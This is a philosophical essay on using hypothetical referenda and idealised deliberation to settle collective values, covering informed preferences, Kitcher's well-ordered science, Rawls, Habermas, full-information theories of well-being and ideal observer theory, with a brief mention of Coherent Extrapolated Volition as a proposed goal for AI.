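# Idealised deliberation and hypothetical referenda as ways to settle collective values

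## What is a hypothetical referendum under ideal conditions?

A hypothetical referendum under ideal conditions is the vote that a group of people would cast on a question if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned well and had discussed it on fair terms. Philosophers, political scientists and some AI researchers have proposed using the result of this imagined vote to settle what a group values or what it should do. Their proposals range from how a country should spend its research money to what goals a very powerful AI system should have.

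In the simplest case, a single voter who cares a great deal about the environment has to choose between two policies. Policy A would be disastrous for the environment and policy B would be good for it, but their effects are otherwise the same. She mixes them up and votes for A. Her ballot has to be counted for A, but if she discovered her mistake, she would probably deny that she had ever wanted A, since she chose it only because she thought it had B's effects. Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen (2023) use this example in *As we like it*, a paper on the United Kingdom's 2016 vote to leave the European Union, to argue that her true preference is for B. This is her informed preference, the one she would have if somebody corrected her relevant false beliefs and filled in what she does not know.

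The example is easy because the voter has made only one mistake and would agree at once that she had made it. A real voter is more likely to be weighing jobs, taxes and the environment together, with many half-formed beliefs about each, and even she may find it hard to tell which of those beliefs influenced her vote.

Suppose an electorate of 100 people votes on the same question, 58 for A and 42 for B, but 12 of the A voters chose A only because they had the effects reversed. With that mistake corrected, the count becomes 46 for A and 54 for B. Under majority rule, the informed electorate picks B. If the law required a two-thirds majority, it would pick neither. So what "the people" would choose depends partly on a decision rule, the rule that turns individual judgements into one collective answer, and better information does not determine which rule to use.

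In the actual British referendum, 51.9% voted to leave and 48.1% to remain, and politicians on both sides have appealed to "the will of the people" ever since. Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen define that will as the preferences people would have reported if they had been better informed. On their definition, the official count is evidence of the will of the people, but it may be misleading. Somebody who thinks the will of the people just is whatever the majority voted for will reject this definition, and the two-policies example doesn't refute that view. The example shows that a voter can choose something she would disown, but it leaves open whether a government should act on her actual choice or her informed preference.

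### Imaginary stakes and imaginary voters

"Hypothetical" has two senses in this literature that are easy to confuse because both involve a referendum that does not really take place.

By "hypothetical referendum", economists usually mean a vote on a payment that nobody will collect. They use such votes to estimate what people would pay for things that have no market price, such as clean groundwater. In 1998 the economist Laura Taylor, in *Incentive Compatible Referenda and the Valuation of Environmental Goods*, compared a hypothetical vote with a real one. Students at Georgia State University voted in groups of at most thirty on whether everyone in the room would give $10 to a non-profit centre in New Mexico. The centre would use the money to send low-income households in Albuquerque a guide explaining whether their wells were likely to contain toxic substances. In some groups, if more than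 half voted yes, everyone had to pay, including those who had voted no. Other groups heard the same script worded hypothetically and were told to vote as though real cash were at stake.

Of the 77 students who voted with imaginary money, 58.4% voted yes, 17.9 percentage points more than among the 79 students who stood to lose $10. Both samples were small and consisted only of students, but an earlier study supports the result. In *Are Hypothetical Referenda Incentive Compatible?*, Cummings, Elliott and colleagues (1997) tested whether people reveal their true preferences in a hypothetical ballot and concluded that they do not.

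The students in Taylor's two conditions received the same description of the wells and the guide, and only the cost of a yes vote differed. In a hypothetical referendum under ideal conditions, the stakes can be real, but the voters are imaginary. An example is the British referendum with all its consequences, but with each voter replaced by a version of the same person who knows more about the European Union. Nobody can hold that vote, because those voters do not exist.

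"Under ideal conditions" refers to imaginary voters, which is a different sense of "hypothetical" from a pretend ballot. One study can involve both senses. In a deliberative poll, for example, a sample of the public reads balanced material, talks in groups, questions experts and then answers a questionnaire that often binds nobody. The two senses still raise different worries. People are generous with money they will never have to hand over, which is a reason to distrust pretend ballots but is very little evidence about whether better-informed people would want something else.

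### Idealised deliberation and the ideal verdict

Correcting each voter's beliefs in private gives a set of informed preferences. Most philosophers in this debate want more than that, so they imagine an idealised deliberation in which people have full information, reason well and discuss the question with one another on fair terms before they decide.

The discussion can change votes in ways that information alone would not. Suppose policy B in the example would also close a plant that employs 300 people. The voter knows this but has never given it much thought. Then a man who works there describes what the closure would do to his family, and she finds that she cares about it more than she expected. Her vote may change even though she has learned hardly any new facts about the policy. An electorate whose members each read an accurate briefing at home could therefore vote differently from one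 whose members read the same briefing and then discussed it.

The ideal verdict is the answer that an idealised deliberation would give, whether or not anyone can find it out. There may be a fact about how a patient would have reacted to a drug she never took, even if no doctor can now discover it. People who appeal to an ideal verdict assume that there is a similar fact about what a group would have decided. This assumption could be false, because the same people, equally well informed, might reach one answer if they talked on Monday and another if they talked on Tuesday. In that case there would be no single ideal verdict.

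Authors use other names for much the same idea. The philosopher Arnon Keren, in *Science and Informed, Counterfactual, Democratic Consent*, calls it a "Counterfactual Informed Democratic Decision", while Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen write of the will of the people. Authors also differ in how far they idealise the conditions. Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen require only that voters have the facts right, while others also set requirements for how people treat each other in the discussion.

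### Three claims about the verdict

Even if somebody knew the ideal verdict on some question, people who agreed about that verdict could still have quite different views about what follows from it, as a case from medical research shows.

Critics of medical research estimate that only ten per cent of the resources for health research go to the diseases that cause ninety per cent of humanity's burden of disease, a disparity they call the "10/90 gap". The neglected diseases mostly affect the poor. The philosopher of science Philip Kitcher agrees that this is wrong, and he proposes judging it by what informed citizens would choose to fund after an ideal discussion. For the sake of example, we can assume they would choose to move a large part of the money to the diseases of the poor.

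The constitutive claim is that the move is right because the ideal verdict favours it, and that there is no further standard the deliberators could have failed to meet. Keren (2013), in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*, reads Kitcher as holding that the imagined procedure determines the correct answer. Some theories in moral philosophy similarly define right action by the approval of an imagined, fully informed judge. *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* (2006) notes that, on these theories, the judge's approval makes an action right, rather than the judge detecting that it was already right.

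On the evidential claim, the ideal verdict is evidence of an answer that is right for other reasons. Moving the money might be right because a child with malaria matters as much as a child with a rare disease in a rich country. People who have learned the figures and listened to the families concerned are more likely to notice this than people who have done neither, so their verdict deserves attention. Similarly, a second medical opinion can reveal an illness or be mistaken, but it does not cause the illness.

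Defenders of the authority claim hold that actual citizens or governments ought to comply with the ideal verdict even where it is not the best answer. They model this on an ordinary election, after which the losing party has to leave office even if the voters chose badly.

A health minister might accept only the evidential claim. When she learns from the ideal verdict that so many informed people would have disagreed with her budget, she reopens it and looks for interests she has overlooked. If she is still convinced after a careful search that her allocation would save more lives, she keeps it and does not think she has broken any duty. Keren's position is close to hers. He thinks the imagined deliberation can serve as a heuristic that helps in the search for the right answer and can warn that something has gone wrong, but he denies that its outcome has any "authority or legitimizing force".

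Her deputy accepts only the authority claim. He thinks that because taxpayers fund the research, the decision they would make if informed should bind the ministry, whether or not it is wise. An adviser accepts only the constitutive claim, that the ideal verdict determines which allocation is right. The adviser thinks the ministry must still carry out the budget parliament passed, because only actual votes can bind it. The adviser cannot also hold the evidential claim about the same question, because evidence has to be evidence of something separate from itself.

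It is not always clear which of these claims an author is making. Keren notes that James Fishkin, the political scientist who invented the deliberative poll, thinks it is important to know what an informed public would decide, but is not always clear about what kind of importance this knowledge has.

### Questions of value, fact and policy

What an imagined vote could settle also depends on the kind of question people vote on. In the two-policies example, whether A or B harms the environment is a question of fact. How much the environment matters compared with cheap electricity is a question of value. Whether to adopt A or B is a question of policy, and answering it normally requires answering the other two. This is easy to miss in the example because the voter's values are given and the policies are otherwise identical, so one fact decides the choice until the plant closure is added.

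The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas made a related distinction between claims to truth and claims to rightness in his theory of how people reach agreement. A claim to truth is about how things are in the world, such as that there is a mug on the desk, whereas a claim to rightness is about what somebody should do or what is good in a situation (Epoché Magazine, 2023).

Taylor's ballot contains all three kinds of question. Whether toxic substances have reached a well in Albuquerque is a question of fact. A chemist could answer it by testing a sample, and a unanimous vote by the students that the water was clean would not change the result. Whether students in Georgia owe anything to strangers in New Mexico is a question of value, which no laboratory test can settle. The proposal the students voted on, that everyone in the room should pay $10, is a policy.

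Kitcher builds this difference into his account of science in a democracy. *Science in a Democratic Society*, Matthew Brown's review of Kitcher's 2011 book of the same title, reports that Kitcher asks the public to defer to scientific experts where appropriate, but holds that nobody is an expert on value judgements. Scientific work can also involve value judgements, however. Brown describes a 1953 argument by the philosopher Richard Rudner that scientists have to decide how much evidence is enough, and ought to consider what happens if they are wrong. A chemist who wrongly calls a well safe may poison a family, while one who wrongly calls it unsafe puts the family to needless expense, so she has reason to demand stronger evidence before she calls it safe. Her standard of proof then rests partly on a value judgement, even though the presence of poison in the well is a matter of fact.

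### Where the idea comes from

Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in *Whether the General Will Is Fallible*, a chapter of *The Social Contract* (1762), held that citizens who had adequate information and did not communicate with one another would always arrive at the general will, which aims at the common interest. Ideal observer theorists replace the citizens with a single imagined judge who knows all the facts. Roderick Firth is the best-known modern defender of this view, and some readers count David Hume and Adam Smith among its proponents. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), asked which principles people would choose for their society from an "original position" in which none of them knew what their place in it would be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, Habermas (1929–2026) took as his standard an inclusive discussion among equals, free of social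 and economic pressures.

Fishkin proposed the deliberative poll in 1988. *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, presents the changes of opinion these polls record as the conclusions the public would reach with more information and engagement. Kitcher extended his standard from research funding to ethics as a whole. Under the extended standard, people should accept an ethical conclusion if and only if an ideal conversation among all human beings, present and future, would endorse it. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed that a future superintelligent AI should act on humanity's extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster" and had grown up further together.

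## Which conditions would make the deliberation ideal?

Anyone who appeals to an ideal verdict has to say which conditions they mean, because different conditions can produce different verdicts. Rousseau thought a good collective decision required that citizens not communicate with one another, while Habermas thought an agreement counted only if people reached it through discussion. Most proposals cover what people know, how well they reason, whether anyone can pressure them, what they are trying to achieve, how long they have, and who takes part.

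### What each condition changes

Suppose a town is about to vote 55 to 45 to let a bottling company pump groundwater. A hydrologist has worked out that the pumping would dry up the shallow wells on the east side within five years, but nobody has read her report. Requiring voters to know the relevant facts could reverse the result, just as correcting the mix-up between policies A and B did.

People can also draw the wrong conclusion from the right facts. Say that 10 of the county's 1,000 wells are contaminated, and that a cheap test catches all of these but also wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. The test will flag the 10 bad wells and about 50 good ones, so a flagged well has only a one-in-six chance of being contaminated. A voter who hears "5%" may conclude that a flagged well is 95% likely to be contaminated and vote to seal all the flagged wells, while one who works out the correct odds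 from the same figures will probably want a second test first.

Power is harder to idealise away. The American political philosopher Joshua Cohen, in a passage reproduced in Crooked Timber's *Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power* (2009), argues that firms able to move their investment elsewhere at little cost are unlikely to accept reasoned deliberation about labour standards. The bottling company might likewise threaten to close its warehouse in the town if it loses the vote, and a dozen warehouse workers who oppose the pumping might then vote for it. The closure differs from the ordinary consequences that informed voters ought to consider, because the company chooses whether to bring it about and the threat would be pointless if the company had to accept the town's decision. An ideal deliberation without threats therefore shows what the town would choose if the company were weaker than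 it is.

Even informed, clear-headed and unthreatened voters may not care about each other. If 80 of the 100 voters get their water from the mains and expect a $50 tax cut from the deal, they can vote to let the other 20 lose their wells without making any error. Voters looking for terms that all 100 could accept might insist that the company first pay for new pipes. Requiring voters to look for such terms is a requirement on their motivation, and it is more contentious than the others because a voter can be selfish without having missed any fact.

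Time matters because some claims take longer to check than to make. If the company's engineer announces fifteen minutes before a vote that the wells will refill every winter, and the hydrologist needs two days to show that they won't, the company may win a vote it might have lost the following week. Imagined deliberators can have as long as they need, without work cutting the discussion short.

Finally, 50 people in a village down the valley may depend on the same groundwater. If they get a vote and all oppose the pumping, the original count of 55 to 45 in favour becomes 95 to 55 against.

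### Four descriptions of the ideal

In his early work Habermas called his version the "ideal speech situation". Anyone who can speak and act may take part, question or introduce any assertion, and express their attitudes, desires and needs, and nobody may use coercion to stop them. These rules are meant to ensure that participants change their minds only because of a better argument. They let people challenge false claims but don't require anyone to be well informed at the start, so a falsehood can survive if nobody present has any reason to doubt it. Habermas later proposed that a moral norm is valid only if everyone affected could freely accept the foreseeable effects of people generally following it. Under this test, the owners of the shallow wells could reject the pumping even though they are a minority.

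Cohen (1989), in *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy*, applied a similar ideal to the political institutions of a whole society. His participants are free and equal, must give reasons for their proposals, and aim for a consensus based on those reasons, with a majority vote if that fails. According to a summary of the article, also titled *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy* (2011), he thought that democratic politics should focus on the common good and should shape citizens' identities and interests in ways that help them form a shared idea of it. So a voter might leave Cohen's procedure wanting something she didn't want before, even if it hadn't corrected any false belief. In a passage that Peter quotes in *Deliberative Democracy*, Cohen adds that citizens regard their basic institutions as legitimate so far as these provide a framework for free public deliberation. He therefore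 wanted actual parliaments and parties to resemble the ideal, which is why the mobile firms worried him.

Rawls idealised deliberation by taking information away. The people in his original position know general facts about economics and psychology, but a "veil of ignorance" hides from each of them her own wealth, talents, social position, religion and idea of a good life. Rawls assumed that they would pursue their own interests and not care particularly about one another. He argued that they would choose equal basic liberties for everyone, and would allow economic inequalities only if they were attached to positions open to all on fair terms and benefited the worst off. The veil makes self-interested people behave somewhat as though they were impartial. A voter who doesn't know whether she has mains water or a shallow well will not give up the wells for $50, since one of them may be hers.

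The philosopher Michael Sandel objected that the chooser behind Rawls's veil of ignorance is too abstract and too "unencumbered" by the particular contexts that make decisions possible (cited in Murphy, 1999). A devout voter, for example, may feel that someone who has forgotten her religion cannot speak for her. The veil also makes discussion almost unnecessary, because everyone behind it has the same information and motives. Rawls therefore accepted that one person picked at random could choose for all of them.

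Requiring full information causes a similar problem. In *Is the Ideal of a Deliberative Democracy Coherent?*, the philosopher Cristina Lafont points out that if everybody already has all the information, it is unclear what they would need to discuss. In the plant-closure example, the worker could change the voter's mind because he knew something about his family's life that she did not. Lafont proposes a less demanding ideal, in which deliberators consider all the views and arguments available at the time, which real people can at least attempt. They look for a decision they can justify to everyone who will have to comply with it.

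Kitcher's ideal conversation about research funding has the most practical purpose of the four. Jung, Kaiser and Seide (2013) write in *Well-Ordered Philosophy?* that the deliberators must represent all human points of view, know the current state of human knowledge and its prospects, and be committed to "mutual engagement". Jung and colleagues take mutual engagement to mean that the majority does not sacrifice the interests of minorities.

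The deliberators begin by learning what scientists are working on and what they could work on next. Someone who arrived wanting to spend the whole budget on cancer might hear for the first time about a parasitic disease with several promising treatments and no funding. The preferences she states after these lessons are called "tutored". She then hears what the others want and adjusts her preferences again. Finally, the group considers the consequences of each option for its own society, for people elsewhere and for future generations, and tries to reach a consensus.

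The deliberators need experts for that last stage. Suppose the experts estimate that a cancer project has a 5% chance of saving 100,000 lives, an average of 5,000, and that a parasite project has a 40% chance of saving 30,000, an average of 12,000. The deliberators have to take the percentages from the experts, but they decide for themselves whether to maximise the average, or whether it matters that the parasite mostly kills poor children. If the experts disagree, the deliberators see each forecast, the reasons for it, and the track records of the people who made it.

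In Kitcher's 2001 version, a disinterested arbitrator uses the experts' estimates to draw up several possible agendas, and the deliberators vote on them. In *Science's Social Responsibility*, a review of Kitcher's book, Jamieson (2002) notes that no government has to run this cumbersome procedure. Science is "well-ordered", in Kitcher's phrase, if its actual agenda matches the one the procedure would have produced. Some readers complain that nobody can know what that agenda would be, though Kitcher thinks a few cases are already clear, such as the neglect of diseases of the poor.

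### Could anyone be fully informed?

Kitcher requires deliberators to know what science has established, but some philosophers of well-being require much more. On their "full information" accounts, what is good for you is roughly what you would want if you knew everything about the lives open to you, including what it would be like to live them. Peter Railton refined this so that your fully informed self acts as an adviser, and your good is what the adviser would want you to want. Suppose a labourer's informed self has learned mathematics and loves proving theorems. He may want difficult problems for himself without wanting them for the labourer.

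*Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel 1994) argued that the approach is unworkable. To know what a life is like, the informed self apparently has to live it, either on what the forum post *Against utilitarianism* calls the serial model or on what it calls the amnesia model. On the serial model, he lives one life after another and remembers them all. But somebody who remembers being a banker and a sailor cannot find out what it is like to be a monk who has never left his village. On the amnesia model, he forgets each life before he starts the next and gets all the memories back at the end. He then remembers being a monk who thought the banker's life was worthless and a banker who thought the same of the monk's, and he needs some further point of view to decide between them.

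*Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati 1995) starts from choices such as those between a religious life and a secular one, or a life in the arts and one in business. Norlin (1995), who reviewed the article, explains Rosati's argument with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to other people and a life of "resolute obtuseness". Only a certain sort of person can appreciate each life. An adviser who could fully appreciate both would have no personality of her own with which to prefer one. Rosati also doubts that you would have any reason to listen to such an adviser. If she has empathy and you have none, you may not care what she wants, just as somebody who hates chocolate needn't order the pie that an imaginary chocolate-loving self recommends.

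Norlin replies that Rosati has shown only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, and that the problem comes from requiring "full" information. An account that required only everything the person herself is capable of knowing would avoid it. Others have defended the comparison itself. *Against utilitarianism* reports Stephen Campbell's suggestion that the adviser compare lives in pairs and settle for a roughly accurate ranking, as people do with flavours of ice cream. It also describes Anton Tupa's argument that an adviser could judge a life from facts about it without taking up the point of view of the person living it. The philosopher L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience counts against Tupa. Paul (2019) argues in *Reply to Symposiasts* that people cannot accurately imagine or evaluate some experiences beforehand, and so cannot assign a value to having them. On Rosati's other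 point, Beaulieu answers in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that a person's ideals are already part of what motivates her, so a woman who lacks empathy but wishes she had some has a reason to listen to an empathetic adviser.

Asking for less information seems the best reply when a group is voting on a particular question. The town needs people who know what pumping would do to the wells, and the residents of the east side can describe what it is like to depend on one. Nobody needs to have lived every possible life. Sobel's problem returns for decisions that would replace one whole way of life with another, such as closing the only fishing port on an island, because nobody has lived out both futures. Limiting the information also means that somebody has to decide which information is relevant.

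### Who takes part

According to the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The political theorist Robert Goodin, in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), found that the obvious version of this principle is circular, because whom a decision affects depends on what is decided, which depends on who votes. For example, a town might vote on a pumping project that would harm a village down the valley. If the proposal fails, the village loses nothing, so on this version it should not have had a vote, even though its votes might be what defeated the proposal. Goodin concluded that the principle has to cover everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which on most questions means nearly everybody in the world. A hypothetical referendum could include all of them, which a real election can't.

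Lafont's standard is narrower, because she says people owe reasons to those who must comply with their decisions. The villagers do not have to obey the town's by-laws, so on her principle the town could approve the pumping by 55 to 45 without asking them. Both principles sound fair in general terms, but they give opposite results in this case.

Including those who cannot argue is a further difficulty. Habermas's rules admit anyone competent to speak and act, which leaves out infants, animals and people not yet born. Kitcher's conversation about ethics includes future people and, Brown reports, "maybe sentient animals". A thought experiment can easily include them, but it is less clear what they would contribute.

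A four-year-old, for example, might be asked whether to replace a playground with a car park. With an adult's knowledge and reasoning, she may no longer care about the swings, so her idealised self cannot simply speak for her. A trustee, perhaps a parent, could instead argue for what is good for her, but the trustee would need a view about what is good for children before the deliberation starts. Idealising an animal hardly makes sense. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) asks whether someone deciding whether to put down a dog should consult the vastly intelligent being the dog would become with full information. Few owners would think that this being's opinion settled what was best for the dog.

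Future people could learn and argue like anyone else, but which of them will exist depends partly on the decision. If the bottling plant brings workers to the town, some of them will meet and have children who would otherwise never have been born. So no one can list all the future participants before the deliberation, because its outcome helps determine who they are. Rawls avoids needing a list by having his parties not know which generation they belong to. They would then have a selfish reason not to use up the groundwater, since they might belong to a later generation.

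### Thin and thick conditions

A condition is thin if people with very different values could agree on whether a deliberation meets it. Examples are that nobody makes threats and that everybody has the correct test results. A condition such as being "reasonable", "unbiased" or "benevolent" is thick, because applying it requires a judgement about which values or motives are good ones. The main objection to idealised deliberation as a way of settling values can then be set out as an argument:

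1. The conditions of an ideal deliberation are either all thin, or at least some of them are thick.
2. If they are all thin, people with very different values can meet them, so the conditions leave the verdict open.
3. If some are thick, whoever wrote them has already answered some of the questions of value that the deliberation was supposed to answer.
4. So the conditions either leave the verdict open or build in part of the answer.

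Jamieson in effect made this argument against Kitcher's 2001 book. Kitcher believed that well-ordered science would not make the worst off worse off. Jamieson imagines a research policy that would produce enormous benefits for everyone except the very worst off, who would suffer a barely noticeable loss. He saw nothing in the procedure to stop well-informed deliberators who respected each other's preferences from adopting this policy. He suspected that Kitcher had confused his own favoured results with those the procedure would produce.

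In Kitcher's 2011 account, as Brown describes it, the conversation on ethical questions must aim at "serious equality of opportunity for all people to have a worthwhile life". This gives the deliberators a reason to reject Jamieson's policy, but the concern for the worst off now comes from Kitcher's description of the conversation. Kitcher also argues that creationists' scheme of values is bad because it fails the test of mutual engagement. A creationist could fairly reply that the test was written by somebody who already rejected her values. Henry Richardson, another reviewer of the 2011 book, quotes Kitcher's claim that certain considerations would have to figure in any ideal deliberation, and asks whether this is just an elaborate way of calling them obviously important.

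The same difficulty affects conditions that look harmless. The philosopher Fabienne Peter argues that spelling out political equality as a condition of legitimate deliberation leads to a dilemma. If equality means only that everyone may speak, people without education or free time will have little influence. If it also requires a fair distribution of education and free time, citizens have to settle what is fair before they deliberate, and can no longer treat it as an open question. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, considers adding to Railton's account of well-being that the informed adviser must be benevolent. Since benevolence means wanting to promote somebody's well-being, the definition would then be circular.

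Habermas's reply to the third premise is that his rules come from the practice of arguing, so anyone who seriously tries to convince another person has already accepted them. This is partly plausible, since it would be odd to claim to have convinced someone by threatening him. But a person can argue honestly with her neighbours and still refuse to include the next village, so the practice of arguing doesn't obviously establish who has to be included.

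Rawls acknowledged that his conditions contained values. He adjusted his description of the original position until the principles it produced fitted the moral judgements he was most confident about, and he was prepared to revise those judgements too. Used this way, an imagined choice helps people work out what their beliefs about fairness commit them to, but it is less useful to someone who does not share those beliefs.

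The third premise also proves less than it appears to. A rule against threats expresses a value, but it doesn't determine whether to fund research on cancer or on parasites, and people who disagree about that can accept the rule. A thick condition is a problem when it contains the value in dispute. Kitcher's deliberators could therefore settle many questions about the research budget without circularity, but they couldn't use the procedure to find out whether equality of opportunity matters, because anyone who thought it didn't wouldn't qualify as a deliberator.

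### Is there one right way to idealise?

Carlsmith asks whether anything could pick out one set of conditions as correct. He writes mainly about individuals, and about the view that you should value whatever an idealised version of you would value. Suppose you are an altruist, and you learn of a novel that contains no false statements or bad arguments but reliably turns its readers into egoists, and would do the same to you. Your idealised self might or might not have read it. You now think of its effect as brainwashing, but after reading it you would think it had helped you see the truth.

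Carlsmith doubts that knowing all the facts would be enough to make deliberation ideal. If knowing some facts does not tell you how to weigh loyalty to your family against concern for strangers, knowing the rest may not either. Another option is to count you as idealised once you have reflected in the way you now approve of, but people are often torn about how to reflect, and some approve of methods that would keep them ignorant for ever. The remaining option is to use the procedure your idealised self would approve of, which is circular. Carlsmith compares it to saying that the best voting procedure is the one the best voting procedure would select. This condition is also too easy to satisfy, since a person brainwashed into caring only about paperclips might well approve of the brainwashing.

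Any limit on how far to idealise the deliberation also looks arbitrary. If ten copies of you reflecting for a thousand years would be a good guide to your values, it is hard to say why a hundred copies reflecting for a million years would not be better.

Some defenders suggest borrowing the standards of reasoning that work in subjects where people can check their answers, such as mathematics and physics. For example, physicists have done well by preferring simple theories, so perhaps people should do the same when they reflect on morality. Carlsmith replies that this works in physics because the truth there is often simple, but on the view he is discussing, there is no independent truth about values that a preference for simplicity could help people find.

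Others hope that the choice of procedure will not matter because all the good ones will reach the same result, but that claim needs its own evidence. A more modest defence tolerates some vagueness. Some people are bald even though nobody can say exactly how many hairs a bald man may have, and Carlsmith grants that none of his remotely plausible idealised selves would devote their lives to eating bricks or torturing cats. The same defence could work for a group. If the ideal conversation would lead to some money going towards the diseases of the poor under every serious description of it, it matters little which description is correct. But the result of the town's vote depends on the description, because the pumping goes ahead if only those who must obey the decision take part, and does not if everyone it might affect does.

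## Does an ideal verdict make an answer right, or only indicate it?

Suppose that, on every serious description of the ideal conversation, the verdict would be to move research money towards the diseases of the poor. The constitutive claim is that this verdict would make the move right, while the evidential claim is that it would only be a sign that the move was right anyway.

The constitutive claim lets imaginary people settle what real people should value, which may seem strange. It is easier to understand as a repair to a cruder theory, which says that an act is wrong for you if you disapprove of it. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) argues that if this theory were true, nobody could be mistaken about morality, so nobody would have any reason to think harder about it. If wrongness depends instead on what you would disapprove of after learning the facts and thinking them through,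 you can be mistaken now, but values still come from what people care about.

### Versions of the constitutive claim

Firth, in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), proposed that to call an act right is to say that any ideal observer would react to it with something like approval. This observer knows every non-ethical fact, can vividly imagine everybody's experience, and has no personal stake, no particular passions and no inconsistent attitudes, but is otherwise a normal person. The facts have to be non-ethical because an observer who already knew which acts were right would only be reporting that knowledge.

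Firth's theory gives everyone the same standard. If a slave trader says the trade is permissible and a Quaker says it isn't, they disagree about how the same observer would react, so at most one of them is correct. On the cruder theory, each would only be reporting his own attitude, and both could be right. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends Firth's theory on the ground that it makes such disagreements genuine. But Ben-Moshe objects in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory* that the observer is so unlike a human being that it is unclear why the slave trader should care what it thinks.

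Railton's ideal adviser is the person's own informed self. In one of his examples, a traveller who feels ill craves milk without realising that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. His informed self would want him to drink clear fluids. Railton meant this as an account of the traveller's own good. For moral rightness, he looked to what people would approve of if they were fully informed and counted everybody's interests equally.

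Michael Smith was more concerned with motivation. In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989), he began from three propositions that each look plausible but seem inconsistent together: moral judgements express beliefs, they have some necessary connection with being motivated to act, and motivation requires a desire. They seem to conflict because a belief doesn't normally bring a desire with it; a person can believe it is raining without wanting anything in particular.

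Smith's solution in *The Moral Problem* (1994) was that a belief about what is right is a belief about what everybody would want if fully rational. A woman who believes that she would want to give blood if she were fully rational, but does not want to, is failing by her own standard, much like somebody who accepts the premises of an argument but refuses the conclusion. To the extent that she is rational, her belief will lead her to want to give blood. This solution depends on all fully rational people converging on the same desires, whatever they wanted at the start. Smith accepted that if they would not converge, there are no reasons of the kind he was describing.

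The constitutive claim can also apply to a group. Lewis, in the same symposium, took values to be whatever "we" would be disposed to value if we could fully imagine them, which leaves open who "we" are. In political philosophy, David Gauthier held that the outcome of deliberation about a constitution is "constitutive of justice among individuals". Estlund (1993), in *Who's Afraid of Deliberative Democracy?*, takes this to mean that the deliberators have no independent standard of justice to aim at.

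All these philosophers can allow for moral error without having to believe in values that exist independently of anybody's attitudes. Such values are hard to fit into the world that science describes, and it is hard to see how people would find out about them.

### The Euthyphro dilemma

In Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. With imagined deliberators in place of the gods, the problem for the constitutive claim is this:

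1. Either the deliberators favour the funding change because it is right, or it is right because they favour it.
2. If they favour it because it is right, it was right independently of their verdict, and the constitutive claim is false.
3. If it is right because they favour it, they either have good reasons for favouring it or have none.
4. If they have good reasons, such as the number of children who die of malaria, those reasons make the change right without any help from the verdict.
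5. If they have no good reasons, their verdict is arbitrary, and they could have made any policy right by favouring it.
6. So the constitutive claim either is false or makes rightness arbitrary.

Defenders can resist the fourth premise. A joke may be funny because of its timing, but the timing would not make it funny if nobody who understood the joke could be amused by it. Perhaps the deaths of children are a reason to fund malaria research in a similar way. The deliberators' choice isn't random, because they are responding to the deaths, but the deaths count as a reason only because people would respond to them this way.

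On the simplest version of this theory, a drug that made everybody enjoy other people's pain would make cruelty right. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, which sets out Yudkowsky's proposal, avoids this result by tying the standard to the speaker's present mind. She uses "right" to mean what an idealised version of that mind would want, so drugging her later doesn't change the standard. We can therefore say that the drugged people act wrongly, but their standard is fixed by the minds they have, so they can say the same about us.

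The deliberators face another difficulty. Estlund describes the legal scholar Frank Michelman's view that a vote in a deliberative democracy represents a "pooling of judgments", and a judgement has to be about something. If "policy A is right" means that the group would favour A after discussing it, then a member who asks whether A is right is trying to predict what the group will say. If all 100 members did this, each would be waiting to hear from the other 99, and nobody would discuss the policy's effect on malaria. They could avoid this circularity by discussing only what would happen to the children and how much they care about it, without asking what is right. That reasonably describes how friends choose a restaurant, but people who argued about slavery thought they were arguing about whether it was wrong.

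The philosopher Nick Zangwill made a related objection about motives, that people sometimes do something because it is right and not because they want an imaginary judge to approve of them. Kawall (2004), in *Moral Response-Dependence, Ideal Observers, and the Motive of Duty*, and Ben-Moshe both reply. Ben-Moshe answers that wanting to be worthy of approval differs from wanting approval. A boy whose mother praises him for his brother's drawing will probably come to find the praise unsatisfying, because he wants praise only for what he did. This reply makes the motive look less vain, but it doesn't explain why the imaginary judge gets to decide what is worthy.

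### Enoch's question and Sobel's answer

If the verdict makes an answer right, it is also puzzling that the deliberators need to be well informed. The philosopher David Enoch pressed this point in *Why Idealize?* (2005). *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) sets out Enoch's argument and then replies to it.

Enoch compares the deliberators to a watch. It makes sense to charge a watch's battery before relying on it because a charged watch is more likely to show the correct time, which does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, every reading would be correct and there would be no such reason to charge the battery. Similarly, it makes sense to inform the deliberators if they are trying to detect an answer that exists independently of their verdict. Someone who makes the constitutive claim denies that there is such an answer, so she needs another reason to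 inform them.

A defender of idealisation might say that informed attitudes give more plausible results than actual ones. Enoch replies that many theories could be adjusted to give the same results, so this one still needs something else in its favour. She might add that people trust an informed opinion more than an ignorant one. Enoch thinks they do so because they believe, perhaps mistakenly, that informed people are better at detecting values. He concedes that his objection does not refute someone who openly proposes to replace the ordinary idea of value with a slightly different one. Sobel notes that this concession weakens Enoch's conclusion, since Lewis, Railton and other leading defenders had offered the approach as that kind of replacement.

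Sobel's own answer is that information ensures a desire is for the thing as it really is. A woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart may not know that they are incompatible and would be miserable together. She wants the marriage she imagines, which she cannot have. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick had already defined the desirable as what somebody would desire if she had a "perfect forecast" of getting it, including how it would feel.

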